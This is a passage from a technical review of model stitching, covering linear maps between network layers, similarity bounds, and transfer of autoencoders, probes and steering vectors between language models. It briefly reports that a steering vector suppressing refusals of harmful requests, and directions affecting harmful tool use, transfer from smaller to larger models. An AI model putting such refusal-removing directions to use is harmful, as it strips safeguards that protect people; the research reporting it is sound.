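Channel counts grow in later stages of the network, but at every stage the widest sender's stitch has eight times as many weights as the narrowest sender's. Stitch size therefore rises with sender width, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

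The narrow sender's failure is easy to explain without any difference in the quality of its features. Even if each of its 16 channels perfectly copied something in the receiver, the receiver's other 48 dimensions would carry no additional information, and the receiver would probably do worse.

The wide sender's success is also ambiguous. Training on the labels determines which 64 combinations of its 128 channels the stitch passes on. A larger set of features could help the receiver even if none of them was a better version of a feature the receiver already had.

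Two companion experiments suggest that stitch size doesn't fully explain the wide sender's advantage. Bansal and colleagues stitched networks trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 images into the 10,000-image network. They also stitched versions of one network at 40, 80 and 160 epochs (passes through the training data) into the 80-epoch version. All of these networks had the same width, so every sender got a stitch of the same size at a given layer. The better senders again improved the receiver. An improvement therefore doesn't require a larger stitch, and the wide sender's advantage may well come mostly from its activations.

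It is harder to say what those activations share with the receiver's. Bansal and colleagues point out that the better network might have learned only complex features, such as a blue eye or a furry ear, which a network trained on simple features like horizontal lines could not decode. That could have happened, and it might have made the stitch fail. But at a late layer the stitch could also have succeeded by sorting inputs into classes, as in the example of the plumage and shape networks. At the last layer the whole asymmetry is guaranteed, because the stitched network has the sender's error and the wider network is more accurate.

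The width experiment thus supports the claim that the wider network's activations contain at least the information the narrower network's later layers need, in a form that a linear map can extract. It does not establish that the two networks have the same features at different levels of quality. A fairer comparison would give every sender a stitch of the same size, for example by passing on only 16 randomly chosen channels from each. If the wide sender still did better, stitch size could not be the reason. A result without that advantage would be ambiguous, because the random choice might have dropped channels that mattered.

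Csiszárik and colleagues also varied width, but always paired networks of equal width, from one to four times that of a standard ResNet-20. The stitched networks came closer to the receiver's accuracy as width increased. The stitch also grew with the networks, from 16×16 weights to 64×64 at the first level, a sixteenfold increase. Wider networks may be more alike, as in the Anna Karenina picture, but the larger stitches could explain some of the trend.

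### What the theory guarantees

Insulla and colleagues give a mathematical reason why similar networks should stitch well. Let $D$ be the direct-matching error of the best linear stitch. Suppose also that the receiver's later layers never magnify the distance between two activations by more than a factor $\kappa$ (the Lipschitz constant of those layers). If the loss is squared error, then the best stitched network $F$ satisfies

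$$\mathcal{L}(F) \ \le\ \Big(\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(B)} + \kappa\sqrt{D}\Big)^2 .$$

The proof compares the stitched network with the intact receiver on the same input. Their activations at the stitch differ by a root-mean-square distance of $\sqrt{D}$, so their outputs differ by at most $\kappa\sqrt{D}$. The stitched network's distance from the right answer is therefore at most the receiver's distance plus $\kappa\sqrt{D}$.

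If the receiver's loss is 0.04 and $D$ is 0.01, the stitched loss is at most $(0.2 + 0.1)^2 = 0.09$ when $\kappa = 1$. When $\kappa = 10$, the bound is 1.44, which guarantees very little. Each further layer can magnify distances again, so the bound is likely to be loose when many layers follow the stitch.

Insulla and colleagues describe this as a bound by kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA. The two measures are linked by the part of the receiver's variance that the sender explains. This can be written as a sum of how strongly pairs of directions correlate, with one direction from each network. CKA weights each pair by the variance in both networks, while $D$ weights it only by the variance in the receiver. A sender that contains everything the receiver contains, but at different scales, can therefore have a CKA well below 1 and still have $D = 0$.

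If $D$ is small and $\kappa$ is moderate, a good stitch must exist. Insulla and colleagues note that the converse need not hold. In the addition example from the previous section, the penalty was zero even though $D$ was large. Csiszárik and colleagues produced a similar effect in a trained network. They inserted a stitch at one layer of a single ResNet, starting from the identity map, and trained it to keep the accuracy while lowering the CKA between the activations before and after the stitch. CKA fell below 0.7, and the accuracy hardly changed. So the receiver's later layers can work well on activations that differ considerably from their usual ones.

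The theorem therefore makes failure more informative than success. If the best possible stitch has a large penalty, $D$ cannot be small relative to $\kappa$, but a small penalty puts no upper limit on $D$. A researcher can compute $D$ directly by least squares.

Insulla and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain stitching connectivity, since training may align the networks' activations and alignment makes stitching possible. This can be only part of the explanation. Their proof bounds the loss of the least-squares stitch, so where the bound is tight enough to matter, that stitch should perform well. But Csiszárik and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed at several layers with the least-squares stitch, while stitches trained on the task loss still worked there.

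A defender of the Anna Karenina picture can reply that squared error is the wrong test of similarity, because it counts differences that don't affect the later layers' output. Bansal and colleagues describe stitching as a search for a linear map between the representations only in the directions that matter for low loss. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim. If similarity means agreement in whatever the receiver needs for this task, then the stitch in the addition example also counts as a perfect match.

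### Networks assembled from models of different sizes

Engineers have used stitching to build image classifiers from models of unequal width, and their success might seem to be further evidence of shared representations. In *Stitchable Neural Networks*, Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023) wanted a single set of weights that could run with different amounts of computation. They took the tiny, small and base sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers, and stitched the first blocks of one model to the later blocks of the next larger one. This gave 71 networks, including the three originals, whose accuracy on ImageNet rose fairly smoothly with the amount of computation. Six blocks of the small model followed by six of the base model reached 81.5%, compared with 81.9% for the base model alone.

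However, Pan and colleagues trained the DeiT models along with the stitches instead of keeping them frozen. They set each stitch to its least-squares solution on 100 images, then trained all the weights for 50 epochs. They also trained the stitched networks to imitate the outputs of a separate teacher network. After this training, the tiny DeiT model's accuracy on its own had fallen from 72.1% to 70.6%.

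By the standard that Bansal and colleagues set, this is much closer to retraining than to stitching. If the later layers and the sender can adapt to each other, good final accuracy is weak evidence that the two were similar at the start. Pan and colleagues did find that training failed when they began from untrained models, but this shows only that trained weights are a good place to start. Their most relevant result on similarity is a side experiment in which they trained only the stitches, and only some of the combinations did well.

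Pan and colleagues also found that stitching from a small model to a larger one gave better and more stable results than the reverse. Their comparison measures something different from the width experiment, which it seems to contradict. Bansal and colleagues asked whether a sender improves on the receiver's own early layers, while Pan and colleagues asked which direction gives the best accuracy for a given amount of compute, after training all the weights. Most of their small-to-large networks were less accurate than the larger model, so narrow senders did not generally improve wide receivers here either. The instability of large-to-small stitching is harder to reconcile with the width experiment, and Pan and colleagues attribute it to information lost when the stitch shrinks the activations.

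Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, developed a better way to choose where to join the models, then trained the result with the same settings as Pan and colleagues. They attached a linear classifier to every block of both models and read off the class probabilities, $p^A_i$ after block $i$ of the smaller model and $p^B_j$ after block $j$ of the larger. They then looked for positions with a low score

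$$\Gamma(i,j) = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^A_i \,\Vert\, p^B_j\big)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^B_j \,\Vert\, p^B_{j+1}\big)},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over images. The numerator is small where the two models make similar predictions. The denominator is large where the receiver's next block changes its predictions a great deal, and Sanyal and colleagues favour such blocks because they can absorb mismatched activations from the sender. The method thus deliberately seeks out places where the receiver can make up for a difference between the models.

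The choice of positions raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 1.21 percentage points for the same amount of computation. Across stitches in Swin, another family of vision transformers, the score correlated at 0.84 with the accuracy lost relative to the larger model, compared with only 0.28 for CKA. When Sanyal and colleagues trained the linear classifiers on shuffled class labels, the correlation fell to 0.19. The best predictor of a working stitched model was therefore how far the two models agreed about the classes at the stitch, and two models can agree about the classes while relying on different features.

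## Stitching small language models into larger ones

Unlike Pan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues froze both language models and trained only the maps between them. They used three pairs of models, one each from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. Because the models in each pair come from the same family, they share a tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens) and have similar training data.

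### Two maps trained together

If $h$ is the small model's activation at a token and $g$ is the large model's at the same token, the up and down maps introduced earlier are

$$S_\uparrow(h) = hP_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad S_\downarrow(g) = gP_\downarrow + b_\downarrow,$$

and training minimises the sum of four mean squared errors:

$$\operatorname{MSE}\big(S_\uparrow(h), g\big) + \operatorname{MSE}\big(S_\downarrow(g), h\big) + \operatorname{MSE}\big(S_\downarrow(S_\uparrow(h)), h\big) + \operatorname{MSE}\big(S_\uparrow(S_\downarrow(g)), g\big).$$

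The first two terms are for direct matching, one in each direction. The last two penalise the maps for failing to invert each other. Chen and colleagues tried several weights for these penalties and settled on 1, as in the formula.

The maps were trained on 180,000 samples of web text, and their loss was measured on another 1,000. Each stitch pairs a fixed layer in the small model with the layer in the large model whose activations correlate best with it, a choice that favours a good fit. The Pythia and GPT-2 stitches are around the middle of the models, and the Gemma stitch is at about three-quarters of the depth.

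### The loss against both parents

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small → large → small | Large → small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

The stitching penalty compares the stitched network with the receiver, but comparing the stitched network with the small model is just as informative. The small-into-large network does not beat the small model alone in any of the three pairs. GPT-2 comes closest, with a stitched loss of 3.08 against 3.07 for GPT-2 small. That network runs the first six layers of GPT-2 small and then the last 14 of GPT-2 medium, so the 14 layers did about as well as the six they replaced. For Gemma, the stitched loss is 0.76 above the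 small model's, which more than doubles the perplexity.

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close enough to the originals to support weak universality, the idea that models trained on the same data share some of their features. They also note that the weaker model limits the result. However, a stitched model could in principle have a lower loss than the small model, because the large model's later layers might extract more from the small model's activations than the small model's own later layers do. A stitched loss well below the small model's would have been strong evidence that the large model's mechanisms can run on those activations. A loss that only equals the small model's is harder to interpret, because the later layers may be processing poorer inputs in their usual way, or they may mostly be passing on a prediction that the small model had already partly computed.

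Stitching the large model into the small one did not beat the small model either, although wide networks had improved narrow ones in the width experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The training objective probably explains much of the difference. A stitch trained on the task loss can pass on anything useful in the wide network. With direct matching, the stitch is trained only to reproduce the small model's activations, so a perfect match would give exactly the small model's loss.

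### What the round trips measure

The most impressive figures in the table are for activations that go from the small model's space to the large model's and back. The loss rises by 0.02 at most. But neither map runs any layer of the large model, and returning from a wider space is easy. If $P_\uparrow$ has rank $d_A$, then $P_\uparrow P_\uparrow^{+}$ is the identity matrix, and

$$\big(S_\uparrow(h) - b_\uparrow\big)P_\uparrow^{+} = h$$

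for every activation $h$. A matrix of random numbers almost always has this rank, so a random upward map with a suitable downward map would pass the test perfectly. In the experiment, the downward map must also predict the small model's activations from the large model's, but the large-into-small column already measures how well it does that.

The opposite round trip, used earlier to measure how much is lost at the narrow width, is a harder test, but a good compression of the large model could pass it without using the small one. If one trained on only the last of the four terms, which contains no small-model activations, the best maps would project $g$ onto its top $d_A$ principal directions and back. Quemy's projections of GPT-2 medium used no second model and did about as well as the GPT-2 round trip at the same width.

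To learn about the small model from this test, a researcher would need to compare the loss from the round trip with the loss from the best compression of the large model to the same width. If the two were close, requiring a match to the small model would have added little loss, and the part of the large model that corresponds to the small one would be about as useful as the best part of that size.

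### Transferring sparse autoencoders

Researchers often want to know which features a layer represents, where a feature is a property of the input such as "this word is in a list". A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, so its individual values are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a list of thousands. It computes

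$$f = \sigma(hW_e + b_e), \qquad \hat h = fW_d + b_d,$$

where $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f$ to zero. Each remaining entry gives the strength of one feature, and the matching row of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping $f$ sparse.

An autoencoder for the small model can be used on the large one by mapping the large model's activation down, applying the autoencoder and mapping the result back up. Since both maps are affine, the three steps collapse into a single autoencoder for the large model, with weights

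$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \quad b_e' = b_\downarrow W_e + b_e, \quad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow, \quad b_d' = b_d P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow.$$

Its features can detect and write only within $d_A$ dimensions of the large model's space. The table below gives the share of variance that the autoencoders leave unexplained and the extra loss when their output replaces the real activation. The last column repeats the extra loss from the large-to-small-to-large round trip without an autoencoder.

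| Pair | Unexplained variance, small model | Unexplained variance, after transfer | Extra loss, small model | Extra loss, after transfer | Extra loss, round trip only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the limited rank may partly explain these errors. But the plain round trip has the same limit and adds far less error than the transfer. For Gemma, the autoencoder adds 0.50 and the round trip adds 0.30, which together nearly equal the transfer's 0.85. For Pythia, the two add up to 0.51, but the transfer adds 2.16.

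A likely reason is that the downward map stores information about the large model in patterns that the small model rarely produces. The penalty for failing to invert encourages this. The upward map can recover this information, but an autoencoder trained on the small model's activations would tend to discard it. If so, the good round trips for Pythia and GPT-2 depend partly on information that the small model's features do not represent.

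The transferred autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160m, training from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from random weights, even including the computation used for the stitch. The feature directions also moved less during training. The advantage may shrink with longer training, since in the fitted curves the error falls more slowly with added computation from the stitched start. The comparison with random weights shows that the transferred directions are useful, but an autoencoder from an unrelated model might also be a better start than random weights.

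### Which features carry over

Chen and colleagues also looked at which kinds of features transfer. They used a language model to rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but giving it an unrelated meaning. They called a feature structural if it was active in the original and all five rewrites, and semantic otherwise. For example, a feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and one for food would be semantic. For each feature, they multiplied its activation by its direct effect on the score of the actual next token, then correlated this product between the two models.

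In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while representing the core structure of language much as smaller models do. They also suggest that the pattern could come from training on squared error, which favors structural features because they are active more often and account for more variance. This would happen even if the two models shared their rare semantic features perfectly.

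Attention heads often attend to the first token of a text when their usual function doesn't apply. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that increases this attention in a later head, which turns the head off. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature still turned off a later head, but it also activated a different one. A feature can therefore keep its old role in a larger model and gain another. A researcher who checked only the first head would have missed the new role.

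### Probes and steering vectors

A probe reads a property from a model's activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of their values. If the small model's probe has weights $w$, applying it to the large model's mapped activations gives

$$(gP_\downarrow + b_\downarrow)w = g(P_\downarrow w) + b_\downarrow w,$$

so its direction in the large model is $P_\downarrow w$. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary probes from Pythia-70m were about as accurate on Pythia-160m as probes trained there, averaged over eight datasets. They also tested probes that used only a few autoencoder features. Those transferred less well on code and on identifying languages, but retraining the probe on the same features restored the accuracy.

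A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It is usually the average activation on examples of the behaviour minus the average on contrasting examples. A steering vector $v$ from the small model maps to $vP_\uparrow$ in the larger one, without the constant $b_\uparrow$, which cancels when one activation is subtracted from another.

Transferring a steering vector tests whether the stitch maps a particular direction well. A low stitched loss does not show this, because a stitch can reach a low loss on ordinary text while mapping rarely used directions badly. The large model runs all its own layers and takes only one direction from the small model. For the transfer to succeed, that direction must change the large model's behaviour in the same specific way as it changes the small model's. The map is trained on general text, without examples labelled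 for the behaviour, so it has little chance to learn the behaviour itself.

But successful steering does not establish a shared mechanism, as the earlier addition example shows. There the sender has already added the two numbers and represents only their sum $c$, while the receiver still represents both addends and has not yet added them. Adding $\delta$ to $c$ raises the sender's output by $\delta$. The stitch $c \mapsto (\alpha c, (1-\alpha)c)$ maps this change to $(\alpha\delta, (1-\alpha)\delta)$, which also raises the receiver's output by $\delta$, so the steering vector transfers perfectly.

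### Steering between languages

Chen and colleagues tested steering on the Gemma pair by making the models answer English prompts in one of 20 other European languages. They used 163 prompts, none of which asked for another language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language for some of the small-to-large transfers.

| Language | Vector from 9B, used in 9B | Vector from 2B, used in 9B |
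|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 |
| French | 9 | 69 |
| Portuguese | 9 | 62 |
| Italian | 7 | 56 |
| Dutch | 9 | 53 |

Chen and colleagues scored transfer by dividing the transferred vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector, and limited the result to between 0 and 1. The scores peaked at 0 and 1, and the researchers concluded that transfer works well for some languages and poorly for others. The small-to-large results only partly fit this description. French, Portuguese, Italian and Dutch score 1, but mainly because the large model's own vectors failed. Romanian also scores 1, with about 1% success for the transferred vector and none for the large model's own. Two languages in which neither vector worked score 0.

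Averages over all 20 languages are misleading for the same reason. The large model's own vectors succeeded 32% of the time and the transferred ones 22%, but without the four languages in which the transferred vector did much better, the figures are 37% and 13%. Transfer from small to large was therefore poor in most languages. The four successes are still striking, because the direction from the small model worked much better than the one obtained by applying the standard recipe to the large model.

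The failures may be due more to the map than to the models. In Greek, each model's own vector worked on at least 85% of prompts, so both models had a direction for answering in Greek, but the map did not carry one to the other. Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the kind of web text used to train the maps. A map trained on little Greek is less likely to place Greek directions correctly. Steering the chat versions of the models to follow formatting instructions also gave weak results from small to large, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the maps were never trained on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

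### The linear transferability hypothesis

The shared feature space that Bello and colleagues propose, described earlier, would explain why such transfers work. In their notation, turned into rows, the activations of a source model $S$ and a target model $T$ on an input $x$ are

$$h_S(x) = c(x)\,W_U P_S + b_S, \qquad h_T(x) = c(x)\,W_U P_T + b_T,$$

where the rows of $W_U$ are the shared features, $c(x)$ holds their strengths, and $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the two projections. Their derivation of an affine map requires both models to activate the same features at the same strength at the chosen layers. This is a strong assumption for a small and a large model, and a researcher who wants to know whether their representations match would be assuming much of the answer.

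Bello and colleagues took the feature directions of two separately trained autoencoders, one for Gemma-2 2B and one for Gemma-2 9B, each with 16,384 features. They fitted a linear map from the 9B directions (3,584 values each) to the 2B directions (2,304 values each). The total error (the square root of the sum of squared differences) was about 114, much lower than for random matrices of the same shape. They took this as strong evidence that the two feature spaces are linearly related.

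A rough calculation casts doubt on this. Autoencoder training commonly fixes each feature direction at length 1. If it did so here, the 2B matrix has a total norm of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. A regression with 3,584 predictors and 16,384 rows would explain about 22% of the squared norm by chance, which leaves an error of

$$128 \times \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}} \approx 113.$$

The observed error is therefore about what unrelated features would give. That would be expected, because the test pairs feature 1 in one autoencoder with feature 1 in the other, and separate training runs number their features arbitrarily. Random matrices can have a much larger error simply because their entries are larger. The result offers little support for the hypothesis, though it does not refute it.

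The steering experiments are better evidence. Bello and colleagues trained a map from layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B to layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B on ten million tokens of general text. For the chat versions, they added conversations to the training text and transferred a vector that suppresses refusals of harmful requests. GPT-4.1 judged whether the responses were harmless. The transferred vector had about the same effect as the receiving model's own, in both directions. But each average used only 15 responses, so this test could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

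They also used 13 multiple-choice tasks about attitudes and traits, such as narcissism or openness. For each question, they measured how much the large model preferred one answer to the other, once with its own steering vector and once with the transferred vector. The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across tasks. But both sets come from the same large model answering the same questions, so they would correlate even if neither vector did anything. A comparison with the unsteered model, or with a random vector of the same length, would show how much of the correlation comes from the transfer.

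The map may not be unique, so another map with a similar error might have produced different steering effects. Bello and colleagues also add the map's constant term to the transferred vector, even though this term should cancel. Adding it pushes every steering vector partly in the same direction, regardless of its concept.

### Larger gaps in size

Bello and colleagues left open how far apart in size two models can be before linear transfer fails, and several studies from 2026 have extended the range. *VERS* (2026) took a direction from Qwen3-1.7B that shortens the model's reasoning and makes it express less doubt. The direction had the same effect when mapped into larger Qwen3 models, at every size tested up to 235 billion parameters. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) transferred directions that affect harmful tool use from smaller to larger models in three families, up to 70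 billion parameters.

Transferring one direction proved much easier than transferring a whole activation. *VERS* also used a system, trained on the 1.7B model, that describes an activation in words and then rebuilds it from the description. The rebuilt activations explained 63% of the variance in the 1.7B model's own activations, but only 33–39% in activations mapped from two larger models. The descriptions of the mapped activations contained little that was specific to the larger models. A working steering vector is therefore weak evidence that the small model's activations can stand in for the large model's in general.

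The direction may also do little more than switch on an ability that the large model already has. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the activations of Qwen3-4B before and after post-training and mapped it into the base version of Qwen3-14B, which had not been trained for reasoning. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of the post-trained 14B model. Transfers from small to large models usually gave larger relative gains than transfers from large to small. However, they found that success depended on what the target model had learned in pre-training, and that the direction made the model favour successful lines of reasoning it could already produce. The mathematical ability therefore came from the 14B model, and the experiment does not show that it solves problems in the same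 way as the 4B model.

### Models from different families

Model pairs from different families are a harder test because their tokenizers and training data differ. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used neutral text to fit affine maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, then compared how well probes and steering vectors transferred between the same pairs. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's performance above chance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vector, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

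Part of this gap comes from the scale of measurement, since the target's own probes were close to perfect. On a scale without that ceiling, probes kept 65–79% and still did better in nine of the 12 cases. This may be because models differ more in how they use information than in whether they contain it. For example, two models may both represent whether a sentence is true but differ more in how that representation changes their output. The maps may also contribute to the gap, since they explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about the two concepts.

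In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), Murphy and Brostow computed, for each word, the direction in a layer's activations that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared how these directions are arranged in 23 models from five families. Agreement between families rose with model size up to about a billion parameters, then levelled off. Both Pythia models that Chen and colleagues stitched are far smaller, so they may be less alike than larger pairs. Linear maps fitted on 6,000 words could also translate the directions for other words between models from different families, but only between models of similar size.

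A stitch between single layers may be too restrictive. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained maps that combine several source layers to predict each target layer, for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They checked how often the target's true activation for a prompt was the closest one to the mapped activation. For maps from smaller to larger models, this happened for 81% of prompts, compared with 69% when each target layer was predicted from only one source layer at the same relative depth. The improvement was smaller for models of similar size and for large-to-small maps. A large model may therefore spread over several layers what a small model does in one, and a stitch between single layers would then understate their similarity. But maps that combine several layers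 also have more capacity, which may explain part of the improvement.

A good match between activations does not guarantee an effect on behaviour. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted linear maps for 20 pairs of models, mostly from larger models to smaller ones in other families. They used the mapped activations to try to correct the smaller model on questions that only the larger one had answered correctly. On a test of truthfulness, the best settings corrected 14–50% of these answers, depending on the pair. However, the share of variance a map explained was almost unrelated to how many answers it corrected (correlation −0.07).

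The same maps failed on arithmetic problems, where their predictions were much worse than always guessing the average activation. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reasoning occupy separate parts of the activation space. But they fitted each map on fewer than 600 questions, while the activations have thousands of dimensions, so the maps may instead have overfitted their training questions. A map fitted on general text may misplace the directions for a narrow task, as with Greek, but a map fitted on a few examples of that task can more easily succeed through its own capacity.

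Some transfers fail even when the activations seem to match. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) used small neural networks to map activations between three pairs of models from different families. The mapped activation was matched to the correct target activation among 20 candidates 45–50% of the time, against 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted mapped activations into the target model while it generated text. In one pair, the output resembled the original question in 23% of trials, compared with none when the activation came from a different question. In the other two pairs, the insertion had no detectable effect, though with only 30 trials per pair, a weak effect could have gone unnoticed.

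Equal size does not guarantee success either. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) transferred directions for reasoning behaviours from one 7B model to a closely related one. Steering with four of these directions at nine strengths produced no consistent change in accuracy, reasoning length or the behaviours themselves.

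## The case that a successful stitch shows only usable information

Smith and colleagues apply a stricter standard of similarity than Bansal and colleagues do. They count two representations as alike only if both capture the same patterns in the input. By this standard, a network that recognises birds by their song differs from one that recognises them by sight, however accurate both are. They use this standard because image classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are rules that rely on an accidental regularity in the training data and fail elsewhere. A comparison method is of little use if it cannot distinguish a network that learned a shortcut from one that learned the intended rule.

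Smith and colleagues used the same kind of stitch as Bansal and colleagues and trained it on the task loss. They called two networks compatible at a layer if the stitched network was at least as accurate as a baseline, usually the intact receiver.

### Colour and shape

The main experiment used MNIST handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the test images, each digit always had the same colour (red for 0, green for 1 and so on), so a network could classify them by colour or by shape. To control which cue a network learned, Smith and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on digits with random background colours, one to name the digit and the other to name the colour. On the test images, the shape network scored 97.8% and the colour network 100%.

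They then stitched the colour network into the shape network, using images in which colour and digit matched. The stitched network was more accurate than the intact shape network at all five positions tested. Its accuracy was 99.9% with the stitch before the first block of layers. Stitching therefore did not distinguish two networks built to use different cues.

However, the colour network may also have passed on shape. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained classifiers on one feature of an image (shape, texture or colour) and then tried to read the other features from the activations. Training made the irrelevant features harder to read, but accuracy stayed above chance. Even with an untrained ResNet-18, a linear classifier that Smith and colleagues trained on the activations recognised 98% of greyscale digits before the first block and 83% before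 the last layer. A stitch before the first block takes only one convolutional layer from the colour network, and that layer is unlikely to have discarded much information about shape.

Accuracy on these images cannot show which cue the stitched network used, but a test on images whose colour and digit disagree would. If the network used shape, then the colour network's activations do contain shape information, but the successful stitch would still mislead a researcher about what the colour network computes.

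Smith and colleagues also question whether a negative penalty means that the sender has better representations. They trained a third network on plain patches of colour, and it scored only 68.6% on the test images. As a sender, it raised the shape network from 97.8% to 99.9%. With the roles reversed, the shape network raised it from 68.6% to 98.5%. If a negative penalty meant better representations, each network would have better representations than the other. The shape network also improved to 99.5% when stitched to itself, so some of the gain must have come from the stitch. A negative penalty alone is therefore weak evidence of better features. The width experiment by Bansal and colleagues did not produce the same contradiction, however, because wide senders helped narrow receivers but narrow senders did not help wide ones.

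### Stitches between unrelated tasks

To rule out leaks, Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the images. They stitched the sender, trained on colour patches, into a receiver trained on greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitch on colour patches alone. The stitched network had to answer 0 for red, 1 for green and so on. It scored 100% at every position, while the receiver scored 99.0% on its own digits. An untrained sender also reached 100%, so the result did not depend on what the sender had learned.

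In another experiment, they cut a network that classifies greyscale digits at one layer, stitched it back together and trained the stitch with every label moved up by one, so that the right answer for a 7 became 8. This worked at later layers, but accuracy fell at early ones. The result shows that a late stitch can reassign the classes, so that the receiver's later layers treat a 7 as they would normally treat an 8, and that this can't be detected from the accuracy. It doesn't show that different networks can pass as similar, because both halves came from the same network.

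The remaining classifier experiments used ResNet-50s and more realistic data. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Stylized ImageNet alters the textures of the images, so a network trained on it has to rely on shape. The birdsong network classified recordings of ten kinds of bird from images of their sound spectra. The table gives the percentage of correct first guesses for stitches at several positions.

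| Sender into receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 4 | Before block 5 | Before last layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| Ten-class ImageNet into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

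The birdsong result is less striking than it looks. The 88.4% is for photographs and the 78.0% for recordings, so the comparison is between different tasks. The stitch passed only before the last layer, and Insulla and colleagues proved that a linear stitch there can do as well as the sender whatever the receiver represents.

### Clusters without a sender

The noise experiment is harder to dismiss because it had no sender network. Smith and colleagues drew a random activation for each class, made thousands of noisy copies of it to form a cluster, and trained a stitch to pass the clusters to the receiver. With 1,000 clusters, one for each ImageNet class, the stitched network classified almost all of the noisy copies correctly from the third block onward. They conclude that their stitches succeeded largely because the sender's activations formed well-separated clusters, regardless of what information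 had produced them.

The algebra of cluster centres given earlier explains this fully only at the last layer, where each input has a single activation vector. Before the second block of a ResNet-18, each noise centre has 64 channels at 49 grid positions, and the stitch must apply the same map at every position. Ten centres contain 490 channel vectors, but an affine map from 64 dimensions can place at most 65 of them freely, so the stitch cannot turn the ten centres into ten chosen activations of the receiver. The receiver's frozen layers must do part of the sorting, on patterns real images would hardly ever produce. Smith and colleagues accordingly describe the stitch and receiver together as "a complex but fixed probe".

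The random clusters also resemble a trained classifier's late-layer activations fairly well. Vectors with thousands of random values have nearly equal lengths and lie nearly the same distance apart. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents a similar arrangement in trained classifiers, the neural collapse described earlier. The clusters resemble early-layer activations much less, because the noise lacks the spatial structure of a real image's activations.

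Smith and colleagues tested the explanation by making the clusters looser. They stitched the noise into a digit classifier whose own accuracy was 98%. As the noise radius rose from 0.5 to 1.0, the stitched accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. They could therefore make the penalty negative or positive by adjusting the noise, without any sender network.

The fall is in the expected direction but only weakly supports the explanation. An activation at this position has about 2,000 values. If the centres' values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, two centres are about $\sqrt{2000/6} \approx 18$ apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each value also has a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them, so the midpoint is about nine standard deviations from either centre. Smith and colleagues also clipped the values to the range 0 to 1, which reduces the separation slightly. The clusters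 barely overlap even at the largest radius, so the lost accuracy probably comes from the limits of the stitch and receiver. Noise strong enough to merge the clusters would have been a better test.

### What the penalty measures

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) give the argument a formal basis in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They define usable information as how much a representation lowers the loss of a given family of predictors. This depends on the predictors as well as the representation, because a linear predictor cannot use information that only a nonlinear computation can extract.

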